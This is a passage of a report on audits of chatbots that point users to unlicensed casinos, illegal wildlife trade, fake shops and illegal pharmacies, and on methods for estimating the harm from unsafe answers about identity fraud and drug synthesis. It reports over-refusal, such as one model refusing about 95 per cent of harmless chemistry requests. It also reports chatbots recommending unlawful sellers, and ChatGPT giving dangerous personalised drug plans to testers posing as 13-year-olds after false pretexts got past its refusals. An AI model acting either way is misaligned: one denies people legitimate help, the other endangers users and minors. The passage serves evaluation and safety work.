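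Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It said that Copilot draws on various websites, and that automated safety systems, real-time detection of harmful requests and human review help prevent unlawful recommendations. It also encourages users to check the sources. That advice is of little use to a gambler who does not know that the national regulator keeps a register, which an unlicensed casino's website is unlikely to mention.

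Google, Meta, X, Mistral AI and Anthropic did not respond to Investigate Europe's requests for comment. eWeek reports that Google told the Guardian it had designed Gemini to provide helpful information and highlight risks where appropriate.

### The wildlife study

Chatbots did better in a study of the wildlife trade by David Roberts and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent, published in *Conservation Biology*. Miller (2026), in *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade*, reports that Roberts and Nurse tested how the chatbots' safeguards handled requests about threatened and illegally traded species, and how users might bypass those safeguards. Overall, the chatbots were better than a standard Google search at preventing potentially illegal trade. Gemini performed best, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT.

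Some of the platforms gave would-be buyers information about the law, which a plain list of links does not. The chatbots' advantage may come partly from these explanations rather than from a better choice of sellers. Nurse says the study also found links to websites that might be trading in illegal wildlife. An explanation could stop a tourist who did not know a souvenir was illegal, but a determined collector could ignore it and follow the link.

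Protection was strongest for popular animals such as tigers, chimpanzees and slow lorises. It was weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids, which Roberts considers of equal concern. He suggests the difference may reflect society's interests, because the models learn from online text. People write much more about tiger poaching than about stolen orchids.

Another reason may be that garden centres lawfully sell many kinds of orchid, so a chatbot that refused every request for one would turn away many lawful buyers. Refusing to help buy a chimpanzee would inconvenience far fewer people. An auditor could test this explanation by asking about both a common nursery-grown orchid and a protected wild species. If the chatbot named sellers just as readily for both, the lawful trade would not excuse the result. Either way, an audit that covered only tigers and ivory would overstate how well the chatbot's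 safeguards work.

Gemini and Grok were among the platforms that performed best on wildlife, but they recommended unlicensed casinos in all ten countries in the March investigation. Casinos have bonus offers and comparison sites, which may give a chatbot more promotional text to repeat, and the wildlife trade has no equivalent. Developers should not assume that a good result in one market will carry over to another.

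### Podqi's test of fake shops

Podqi's shopping test of November 2026 found risky sites in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that the company checked 6,795 answers. The test covered 151 brands, so there were 45 answers per brand, or 15 from each chatbot if Podqi tested them equally.

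On that assumption, about 9 per cent of all the answers showed a risky site. Across the three chatbots, 57 per cent of those answers recommended the site, 34 per cent mentioned it without comment and 9 per cent warned about it. About one in 20 of all the answers therefore recommended a risky site. According to Landymore, ChatGPT warned about the risky sites in 24 per cent of the answers where it showed them, so Perplexity and Gemini together must have warned in only about 3 per cent of such answers. Gemini showed the fewest risky sites but probably warned about them less often than ChatGPT did.

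The 15 answers about one brand are likely to be similar. In the worst case, if all 15 were identical, each chatbot's result would be only as precise as one based on 151 independent answers. Perplexity's rate would then lie between about 9 and 21 per cent and Gemini's between about 1 and 7 per cent, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be less certain that ChatGPT's rate falls between the two.

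Podqi may gain customers from publicity about fake shops. Product.ai, which checks product claims, has a similar interest, as does Ask Silver, a scam-checking service that found cloned shops, as TechSpot reported. A commercial interest does not make the numbers wrong, but it could influence which questions a company asks and which sites it calls risky. No official register identifies risky shops. Independent reviewers could check a sample of the sites without knowing which chatbot showed each one.

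The reported figures also are not compared with ordinary search results, so it is unclear whether a shopper who typed the same brand names into a search engine would have seen more fake shops or fewer.

### The pharmacy study of 2023

Ashraf and colleagues studied AI search tools when Google's was still an experiment available only in the United States, so their study is now mainly of historical interest. It remains a good example because they asked two standard questions about each generic and brand name and published a count for every drug.

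| Illegal pharmacies among the links | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription-only medicines | 6 of 92 (6.5%) | 21 of 86 (24.4%) |
| Controlled drugs | 12 of 44 (27.3%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| All links | 18 of 136 (13.2%) | 24 of 126 (19.0%) |
| Links to pharmacies only | 18 of 53 (34.0%) | 24 of 71 (33.8%) |

Wilson's method gives a 95 per cent interval for a proportion and works better for small samples than the simple margin of error. If p is the share of n links that are illegal and z is 1.96, the limits are:

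(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For all links, the interval is about 13 to 27 per cent for Bing and 9 to 20 per cent for Google. The difference between the two totals could easily be due to chance.

These intervals are too narrow because they treat every link as independent, although links in the same answer come from the same search. Bing gave about five links per answer. If the correlation between links in the same answer were 0.2, Bing's 126 links would be about as informative as 68 independent ones, and its interval would widen to roughly 11 to 30 per cent.

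The totals don't show that Bing did much worse than Google on prescription-only medicines, while Google did much worse on controlled drugs. Both differences were statistically significant. Ten of Google's 12 illegal links for controlled drugs were for the anti-anxiety drug alprazolam, sold as Xanax, and the other two were for fentanyl, so Google might have done much better if different controlled drugs had been tested.

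The mix of drugs also determines which tool looks worse overall. About two thirds of the links were for prescription-only medicines, where Bing did badly. If the two groups had counted equally, the illegal share would have been about 17 per cent for Google and 16 per cent for Bing.

The last row of the table removes the difference in another way, by counting only links to pharmacies. Many of the other links led to articles or sites that sold no medicines, and Google gave more of these than Bing did. Across both tools, illegal pharmacies made up 16 per cent of all links but 34 per cent of links to pharmacies. (Ashraf and colleagues give the second figure as 44 of 124 in their discussion, but their table adds up to 42.) The 16 per cent figure describes what a user sees in the answer, while 34 per cent is closer to the risk for someone who skips the articles and goes straight to a pharmacy.

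### AI answers and ordinary search

The earlier European study, which found that 19.8 per cent of links in Google results were compromised, covered only medicines for erectile dysfunction. For the closest match, sildenafil and its brand name Viagra, the two AI tools together gave 3 illegal links out of 44, or about 7 per cent. The AI tools therefore did better than the older search results on this comparison, but the studies used different dates and methods, and the AI figure is based on very few links.

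The semaglutide study is a closer comparison because some of the same researchers collected ordinary Google and Bing results between July and September 2023. The table shows those results next to the AI tools' links for semaglutide and Ozempic.

| Semaglutide | AI search tools | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 47 | 1,080 |
| Links to pharmacies | 22 | 317 |
| Links to illegal pharmacies | 8 | 134 |
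| Illegal share of all links | 17% | 12% |
| Illegal share of pharmacy links | 36% | 42% |

The AI tools look worse than ordinary search when the share is calculated from all links, but better when it is calculated from pharmacy links only. Neither difference means much, because there were so few AI links that the 95 per cent intervals run from about 9 to 30 per cent for the first share and 20 to 57 per cent for the second. The wording also favoured the AI tools, because half of the ordinary search phrases asked for the drug "without prescription", which would tend to bring up illegal sellers, while the questions to the AI tools did not.

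The semaglutide study included test purchases from six illegal pharmacies. Three orders never arrived. The other three contained vials that the researchers judged to be probably substandard or falsified, with more of the drug than the label stated and traces of bacterial toxins. The researchers had picked cheap sellers that appeared often in the search results, so the purchases do not represent all illegal pharmacies. But they suggest that someone who follows a link to one risks their health as well as their money.

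### Why the results differ

The rates in these audits range from 4 per cent of answers to three quarters of replies, but they measure different things.

| Audit | What the testers asked | What the rate counts | Ordinary search baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casinos, March 2026 | Neutral questions and requests for unlicensed sites | Replies | No |
| Wildlife, 2026 | Requests about threatened and illegally traded species | Overall performance of the safeguards | Yes |
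| Fake shops, November 2026 | Where to buy a brand | Answers | No |
| Pharmacies, July 2023 | Where to buy a medicine | Links | No, but a related study used ordinary search |

Part of the gap between the casino and pharmacy results arises because the casino result counts replies and the pharmacy result counts links. If 16 per cent of links are illegal and scattered at random, about 58 per cent of replies with five links will include at least one illegal link (1 − 0.84⁵). Illegal links probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the pharmacy result is still closer to the casino result than the headline numbers suggest.

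How often a chatbot recommends an unlawful seller also depends on how many lawful ones exist. A well-known brand usually has an official shop and several large retailers, so a chatbot has many safe answers. For a prescription medicine it has fewer, and for a casino outside Gamstop it has none. A chatbot with the same safeguards for all three would therefore tend to fail most often on requests for unlicensed casinos, especially if it was trained to name a site whenever a user asked for one.

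Some of the difference can come from when the tests were done, but that effect is hard to separate from everything else. The 2023 tools and the 2026 chatbots are different products, and nobody asked both the same questions. Results can also differ within a single year because of an update or a new list of blocked sites. The only way to see whether a chatbot is improving is to repeat the audit with the same questions and the same way of counting. Auditors can add new questions in each round, as long as they report the results for the original set separately.

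Of the four audits, only the wildlife audit gave chatbots and a search engine the same test, and the chatbots did better. The evidence on casinos and fake shops shows that chatbots recommend illegal or risky sellers, but not that people would be safer using ordinary search.

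## Estimating the harm from help with identity fraud and drug synthesis

Audits and refusal tests count bad answers, but most bad answers do no damage until somebody acts on them. A person who gets a forgery method from a chatbot may never try it. The method may be wrong, or a bank may spot the forged document. Someone who succeeds might have done just as well with a search engine. An estimate of harm needs a figure for how likely each of these possibilities is.

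### From an unsafe answer to a loss

The simplest estimate multiplies five terms:

harm = N × u × q × Δ × L

N is the number of harmful requests, u the unsafe-answer rate, q the share of unsafe answers that are correct and usable, Δ the uplift, and L the average loss per success. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests for help with identity fraud in a year and gives an unsafe answer to 2 per cent of them. Of those answers, 30 per cent are usable, each usable answer raises the person's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and a successful fraud costs the victim $1,000:

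100,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $30,000

Of the 2,000 unsafe answers, 600 are usable, and these lead to 30 extra frauds. All these numbers are invented, as are the ranges in the next table. The table changes one term at a time to show how much the result depends on each.

| Term | Value used | Possible range | Harm across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 | $21,000 to $45,000 |
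| Unsafe-answer rate | 2% | 1% to 3% | $15,000 to $45,000 |
| Share correct and usable | 30% | 10% to 50% | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Uplift | 5 points | 0.2 to 20 points | $1,200 to $120,000 |
| Loss per success | $1,000 | $500 to $3,000 | $15,000 to $90,000 |

Uplift has the widest range because it is the hardest term to observe. A developer can estimate the number of requests from its own traffic and the unsafe-answer rate from tests. Experts can judge whether an answer would work, and crime statistics give some idea of the losses. But measuring uplift requires finding out what the same people would have achieved without the chatbot. Uplift could be zero, or negative if the chatbot misleads them.

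Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which must be converted to the absolute increase in the chance of success, Δ, for use in the formula. If b is the chance of success without the model and r is the ratio, then Δ = b(r − 1). The same ratio can represent a serious problem or a negligible one, depending on b. A 1.5-fold uplift adds 5 percentage points to a 10 per cent chance of success, but only 0.05 points to a 0.1 per cent chance.

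A developer can compare two safeguards on the same requests without knowing the uplift, because halving the unsafe-answer rate halves the estimated harm whatever the uplift is. The dollar figure matters when the developer decides whether the reduction in harm is worth the extra refusals for legitimate users.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. If one in every hundred successful frauds is committed by an organised group that steals $100,000 instead of $1,000, the average loss almost doubles. Such groups are also more likely to keep trying after a refusal and to recognise a good answer, so multiplying separate averages will probably understate the harm they do. For drugs, where the losses include deaths, reporting the expected number of injuries and deaths is clearer than converting everything into money.

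### Three kinds of identity fraud

Identity fraud covers several crimes, and chatbots could contribute differently to each. A criminal who uses a real person's stolen details might have had a chatbot write the message that tricked the victim into revealing them. A criminal who invents a person, often by mixing real and made-up details, might use a chatbot to write a consistent life history. A criminal who forges a document might get help from an image generator. A single fraud can involve all three crimes.

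Stolen identities, invented identities and forged documents also leave different evidence. People whose details are stolen often notice eventually and can complain. When the borrower is invented, no such person exists to complain, so a lender may record the unpaid loan as an ordinary bad debt. A forged document leaves an image that an examiner can inspect, so AI's role is easiest to study in forgery cases.

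Case reports show that criminals use AI for forgery. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on document fraud, describes a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide. A guilty plea is much better evidence than an allegation, but the sales figure doesn't show how many documents passed a check or how much money the buyers stole. OpenAI's threat reports, which describe scammers generating images of passports, have the same limitation.

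The survey also cites a 2025 poll by Forrester and Experian in India, in which 69 per cent of organisations considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents. That figure measures how worried the organisations are, and the checks would have to be tested to find out whether the worry is justified.

### How many forged documents pass a check

In an authorised test, the owner of a document-checking system lets testers submit genuine and fake documents. The testers record the false acceptance rate, which is the share of fakes that pass, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine documents that fail. They need both rates because a system could stop every fake by rejecting every document.

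The US Department of Homeland Security tested ID document validation systems in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted fakes more often than the department's threshold allowed. One system that met the threshold still accepted almost 5.7 per cent of the fakes. Strictness did not guarantee security, since another system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of the fakes.

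A low false acceptance rate protects a bank only if the bank limits repeated attempts. At a rate of 5.7 per cent, someone who submitted ten different fakes would have a 44 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.943¹⁰), if the attempts were independent.

The fakes in this test came from a government laboratory, and Biometric Update does not describe them as AI-made. The results show how weak document checks can be, which affects the share of forgeries that are usable, but not whether AI makes forgeries better. To measure that, testers would have to submit conventional and AI-generated fakes to the same systems and compare acceptance rates.

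*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested several open-source image models and found that they could imitate a document's general appearance but not the physical features that mark a genuine one. This is a reason to expect AI-generated fakes to do worse against a thorough check. It also warns that some verification systems may not inspect those physical features. The same image could therefore fail at one bank and pass at another, so a single pass rate can't describe a model.

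AI could increase fraud even if its fake documents passed checks slightly less often than conventional ones. For example, a forger who made 100 conventional fakes with a pass rate of 8 per cent would get 8 through. If AI let the forger make 1,000 in the same time and only 6 per cent passed, 60 would get through. Testers who compared only pass rates would conclude that AI had made the forger less effective, so they should also record the time and cost of each fake.

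### What official loss figures can show

The FBI's annual report on internet crime now counts AI-related complaints separately, for the first time according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The table uses figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints from the public.

| Crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses |
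|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9bn | $893m | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6bn | $632m | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | $929m | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | 460 | $186m | $1.6m | 0.9% |

These figures may understate AI's role in identity theft, which they put at almost nothing, because a complaint is likely to mention AI only if the victim noticed it. Someone who receives a call from a cloned voice may become suspicious, but a person whose name appears on a fraudulent loan usually never sees the document that the criminal showed the lender. The FBI acknowledges, in discussing investment fraud, that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

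The AI label also covers very different tools. KTVU reports that, according to the FBI, scammers use AI to generate social media profiles, cloned voices and identification documents. The loss figures do not separate these, so it is unclear how much of the $1.6 million involved a chatbot. Some criminals may also have used AI for a task that made no difference, such as correcting the spelling in an email. Because the official figure misses unnoticed AI use but may include these cases, it could be either too low or too high as a measure of the harm AI causes.

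Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this in an August 2026 estimate, summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation put total losses from online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. These figures and its cryptocurrency estimate are all about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it probably applied one multiplier to everything.

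The same multiplier would raise the AI-related identity theft losses from $1.6 million to about $12 million, and a multiplier of three would raise them to about $5 million. Both calculations assume that the AI share among unreported crimes matches the share among reported ones, so neither accounts for victims who complained but did not know that AI was involved.

Banks could produce better evidence by taking a random sample of confirmed identity frauds from their own records and asking document examiners to check the documents for signs of AI generation. The examiners would not be told how much each criminal stole. The banks could then compare how often AI-made and conventional documents passed, how long each fraud lasted and what it cost. This evidence would not depend on what victims happened to notice, though it would not prove that the AI-assisted frauds would have failed without AI.

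### How experts grade a synthesis answer

For drug synthesis, the main problem is deciding whether an unsafe answer would work. Many safety tests grade only the answer's subject. *Chain of Risk* (2026), for example, scores drug answers from 1 to 5. Answers that promote recovery and legal compliance score 1, ways of obtaining controlled substances score 3, instructions for manufacture or trafficking score 4, and answers involving dangerous synthetic drugs or mass distribution score 5. A nonsensical recipe for a dangerous synthetic drug could score 5, so the scale is suitable for checking compliance with a policy but not for estimating harm.

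*ChemSafetyBench* (2024) separated the two questions by giving each synthesis answer one score for quality and another for safety. The AI model GPT-4o judged the quality. Automated grading is quick but risky in chemistry. According to *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), automated graders that work from a written rubric can often miss subtle mistakes that make a whole response useless.

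Some unsafe answers are also invented or badly degraded. Ma and colleagues cite one study in which attacks reduced the quality of answers by up to 92 per cent, and another in which many apparent jailbreak successes were hallucinated. A developer who treated every unsafe answer as usable would greatly overestimate the harm in such cases.

Human chemists can judge the details better. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes an example from ordinary chemistry, in which five experienced chemists and pharmacists graded answers against detailed written rubrics. The graders knew whether each answer came from a model or a human expert in one round but not in another, which helped to show whether knowing the source had biased them.

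A panel grading answers about illegal drugs could score accuracy, completeness and practical knowledge separately. Accuracy means the chemistry is right, and completeness means no essential stage is missing. Practical knowledge is what an experienced chemist knows without being told, such as how to recognise that something has gone wrong. An accurate and complete answer can still be useless to a beginner if it lacks this practical knowledge.

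In the formula for harm, the panel should use the share of answers that get every stage right rather than the average of these scores, because one bad error can ruin the result. If a model describes each of a method's eight stages correctly 90 per cent of the time, its average accuracy is 90 per cent, but all eight stages will be correct in only 43 per cent of answers (0.9⁸), assuming the errors are independent.

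Graders should also record only scores and broad categories of error, because a written correction would turn a failed recipe into a working one for anyone who later obtained the file. Two people should grade each answer independently, so that the developer can see how much the result depends on the grader.

### What the instructions leave out

Someone with perfect instructions for making a drug still needs materials, equipment and skill. Many of the chemicals that drug makers need are under legal controls, so sellers may have to hold a licence, check their customers or report suspicious orders. Developers should assess help with synthesis together with help finding suppliers, because a chatbot that also leads the user to an unregulated supplier lets them avoid these controls.

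Some drugs are harder to make than others. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, a scientific review, lists relative ease of synthesis or modification among the features that make some newer drugs dangerous. It also notes that AI-designed drugs or production methods may prove impossible in practice. A single usability score for "drug synthesis" would therefore combine substances that few people could make with others that take much less skill to make.

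*The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, a paper by a team that builds medical models, notes in its risk assessment that a motivated person can already find material about dangerous substances in libraries and online, but that this material typically omits some of the details needed for illegal use. Graders should therefore compare each answer with what a person could find in a few hours of searching, and note whether the answer correctly supplies the missing details.

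In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested how well recent models understand what happens in a real laboratory. They used unpublished results from their company's experiments, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models did well on basic questions about molecules. But when 12 of them predicted whether a reaction would succeed, they all did worse than a simple statistical model trained on the company's data, except for Claude Opus 5 on one of eight types of reaction. None was significantly better than chance at choosing between two catalysts.

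Most of the models also overestimated the chance that a reaction would work, and more reasoning time did not significantly help. A beginner who relied on them might therefore try reactions that a chemist would reject. This is only indirect evidence about illegal drugs, because the experiments involved ordinary pharmaceutical chemistry. Someone making a well-known drug would also want a method that already works, and a model may be better at recalling an established method than at predicting a new reaction.

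The same benchmark includes requests to synthesise controlled and harmless substances. At the highest reasoning setting, models ranged from refusing almost none of the requests for controlled substances to refusing almost all of them. Wang and colleagues did not make any of the substances, and they describe the models' chemistry as unverified. Their results therefore help estimate the unsafe-answer rate but not the share of usable answers.

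They also combined the two kinds of refusal in one index, the geometric mean of the share of harmless requests answered and the share of controlled ones refused. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored only 23 per cent because it refused nearly everything, including about 95 per cent of harmless requests. GPT-5.5 scored about 85 per cent on established controlled substances but 67 per cent on a second set, mostly designer drugs, which are often chemical relatives of banned ones. A developer who tested only established drugs would have put too low an unsafe-answer rate into the formula.

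### When the instructions are wrong

The five-term product assigns no harm to an incorrect answer. This is roughly right for forged documents, since a bad forgery usually just fails. But a wrong synthesis instruction can cause a fire, release a toxic gas or leave a poisonous impurity in the product. The mistake may hurt the person following the instruction, neighbours or anyone who later takes the drug.

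A developer can calculate the harm from these injuries separately and add it to the estimate. In the earlier example, 1,400 of the 2,000 unsafe answers (70 per cent) were unusable. If the requests had been about drugs and 1 per cent of those unusable answers had each led to an injury costing $5,000, the injuries would have cost $70,000, more than twice the harm from the usable answers. These figures are also invented, but they show why a low accuracy score is not reassuring on its own.

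If the model answered drug synthesis questions with deliberate mistakes as a safeguard, fewer people would succeed in making drugs, but more would be injured trying. The mistakes would also mislead any student or researcher whose legitimate question the model had misjudged, and a refusal avoids both problems.

### Measuring uplift with a randomised trial

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work on the same task with or without AI models, then compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the models.

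Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols or technical instruction, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

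The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely, making no difference, or making success more than twice as likely.

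There were signs of a benefit on parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

The researchers combined the results of the eight-week, 153-participant trial in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, so this second estimate implies an uplift of about 2 percentage points, with a range from −2 to +9 that includes no effect.

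The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. A common formula shows how many people a new trial would need in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require about 317 people in each group, making the trial roughly four times as large. Researchers can learn more from a smaller trial by choosing easier tasks or measuring progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues also did.

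### Why tests on a computer give larger effects

Uplift looks much larger on computer-based tasks than on hands-on ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

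The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Safeguards do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing language models.

The laboratory trial shows why these high scores do not transfer directly to laboratory work. A co-author of that trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, and a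 novice was unlikely to notice these errors.

Real harm may also increase by less than laboratory success does. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, and they had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate.

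### What carries over to drug chemistry and newer models

The method applies to drug synthesis better than the numerical results do. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make an illegal drug, but they could have beginners in a supervised laboratory try to make a harmless compound that requires similar skills. An analyst who did not know who had used AI could then measure the purity and amount of each product. The difference between participants who used AI and those who did not would give an estimate of uplift for that kind of work.

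In chemistry, as with growing cells, there is probably a gap between knowing a method and carrying it out, but the size of the gap may differ. Growing cells requires sterile technique, and one contaminated sample can end the attempt, whereas a chemical reaction may go badly and still leave something a dealer would sell. A trial that counted only pure products as successes would miss the harm from impure ones.

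Hong and colleagues' study excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. These may be the hardest parts of making illegal drugs, so a drug trial that provided both would overstate how many people could succeed in practice. It could also miss any help a chatbot gave with planning purchases or finding equipment. Real drug makers may have months to practise and an experienced partner to ask, while the study's participants had eight weeks and had to work alone.

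The participants were also beginners, most of them undergraduates. A model might help a trained chemist more, because a chemist can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, but the chemist might also have succeeded without it. Developers would need a separate trial to find out which effect is larger.

Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in the sixth week. These models are now more than a year old, and their developers have replaced all of them. Newer models may give better advice, interpret photographs of an experiment more accurately or require less skill from the user. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 applied to the models and people in that trial, so it is not an upper limit for current products. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

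Wang and colleagues' results from August 2026 suggest that much newer models still had weak practical judgement in chemistry. The results are a reason to be cautious about assuming a large uplift, but they don't measure how well a person would do with those models' help. The trial also ran without safety classifiers. A released product with them might give less uplift than the same model without them, so a developer should state which version it tested.

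### ChatGPT and the fictional teenagers

Some of the harm falls on the person who asks. An estimate of this harm should consider whether they follow the advice and whether they are hurt. The uplift term is then the extra chance of injury compared with what they would otherwise have done.

In 2025 researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, alcohol, eating disorders and self-harm. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the group classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. ChatGPT usually gave a warning, then often continued with detailed, personalised plans, including a party schedule that combined alcohol with several illegal drugs.

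ChatGPT's replies did not appear to reflect the user's age when the researchers asked about alcohol from an account set up with a 13-year-old's date of birth. The researchers could easily get round refusals by giving a false reason for asking. In nearly half of cases, ChatGPT offered further information without being asked. It also often gave useful help, such as a crisis line number, so the same reply could be both supportive and dangerous.

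The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations (O'Brien and Ortutay), which is good evidence that chatbots gave replies of this kind. The overall rate depends on the campaign group's own classification of the replies. Because the group chose its questions to test the safeguards, the rate does not show how often real teenagers received such answers. The test measured unsafe answers rather than injuries, since no real teenagers took part.

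Imran Ahmed, who leads the group, argues that a chatbot is worse than a search engine because it produces a plan for one particular person and users see it as a trusted companion. That is a plausible reason to expect some uplift, but the test had no comparison group that used search. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations. The company has since introduced age prediction and stricter rules for minors, so the 2025 rate should not be used to describe the current product.

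A more precise definition would make such tests easier to compare. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of medical answers that classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance. The graders also scored accuracy and completeness. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the audit tested five chatbots in February 2025 on subjects such as cancer and nutrition. The audit did not cover illegal drugs, but its definition would suit answers about them.

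Even an accurate chatbot can leave people worse informed than a search engine would. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study from late 2024 in which participants who used Google identified a medical problem more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 35 per cent for those who used chatbots. The researchers thought the chatbots' medical knowledge was hard to improve, but people tended to give them information slowly and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Someone asking about two drugs might forget to mention a third, so graders who see only a complete, well-written question may underestimate the danger.

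### Overdoses and lawsuits

The Petrie-Flom Center article mentions reports of patients who acted on chatbot drug advice but does not say how many there were or how badly they were hurt. Such reports show that some people follow the advice, but they cannot show whether chatbots increase overdoses overall, because a person who avoided a dangerous combination after a chatbot's warning would not end up in the hospital.

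A lawsuit provides a different kind of evidence. The complaint contains the claimant's allegations, which the company can dispute. A judge's decision to let the claim go ahead does not establish that the allegations are true. A finding about what caused a death can come only from a later judgment or a separate inquiry, such as a coroner's, and a settlement may end the case before anyone makes one.

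In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida alleged that a companion chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide. The court declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let a product liability claim proceed, but it did not find in that ruling that the chatbot had caused his death. The case also did not concern drug advice, so it is not evidence of a chatbot-related overdose.

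To link an overdose to a chatbot, an investigator would need the full conversation, toxicology results and a reliable timeline. The conversation would show whether the chatbot suggested the drug or the amount, and whether it gave a warning that the person ignored. The toxicology results would show whether the person took what the chatbot had described. If the person had already decided to take the drug before asking, the advice could have made the outcome worse, better or no different.

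Poison centres could collect better figures by asking every caller where they got their information, with chatbots, search engines, forums and friends as separate answers, and recording what the person took and how serious the poisoning was. Comparing the sources would still require an estimate of how many people use each one without being poisoned, which a population survey could provide.

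## Responding to failures and meeting legal duties

When a user, journalist or regulator reports a bad answer, estimating the likely harm helps the developer decide how quickly to act. The developer then has to find the cause, protect users in the meantime and check that the correction works. Some laws already require parts of this work, but it is often unclear which chatbots and answers they cover.

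### From a report to a tested correction

Staff should first try to reproduce the failure. They need the exact wording, date, country, account type and model version, because any of these can change the answer. They also need to try more than once, because a failure that affects 10 per cent of replies has only an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 new conversations. If the failure doesn't recur, a saved copy of the reply is still good evidence, since the search results the chatbot used may have changed.

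The severity of a failure depends on what the answer would let someone do, how many people are likely to receive it and how vulnerable they are. A failure on a neutral question usually needs a faster response than one that took an hour of persuasion, because it affects people who weren't looking for anything illegal. Usable instructions for synthesizing a drug are an exception, since a single success could kill someone.

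A quick block protects users while engineers look for the cause. In the casino case, a developer could stop the chatbot from naming any casino in the affected country and have it refer users to the regulator's register instead. The block would also hide licensed casinos, so it should have an end date and a named person responsible for removing it.

The permanent correction depends on where the fault lies, and a few simple tests can narrow that down.

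| What the tests show | Likely fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal sellers appear even with search switched off | The model learned their names in training | Train it not to name sellers from memory, and check names in the finished reply |
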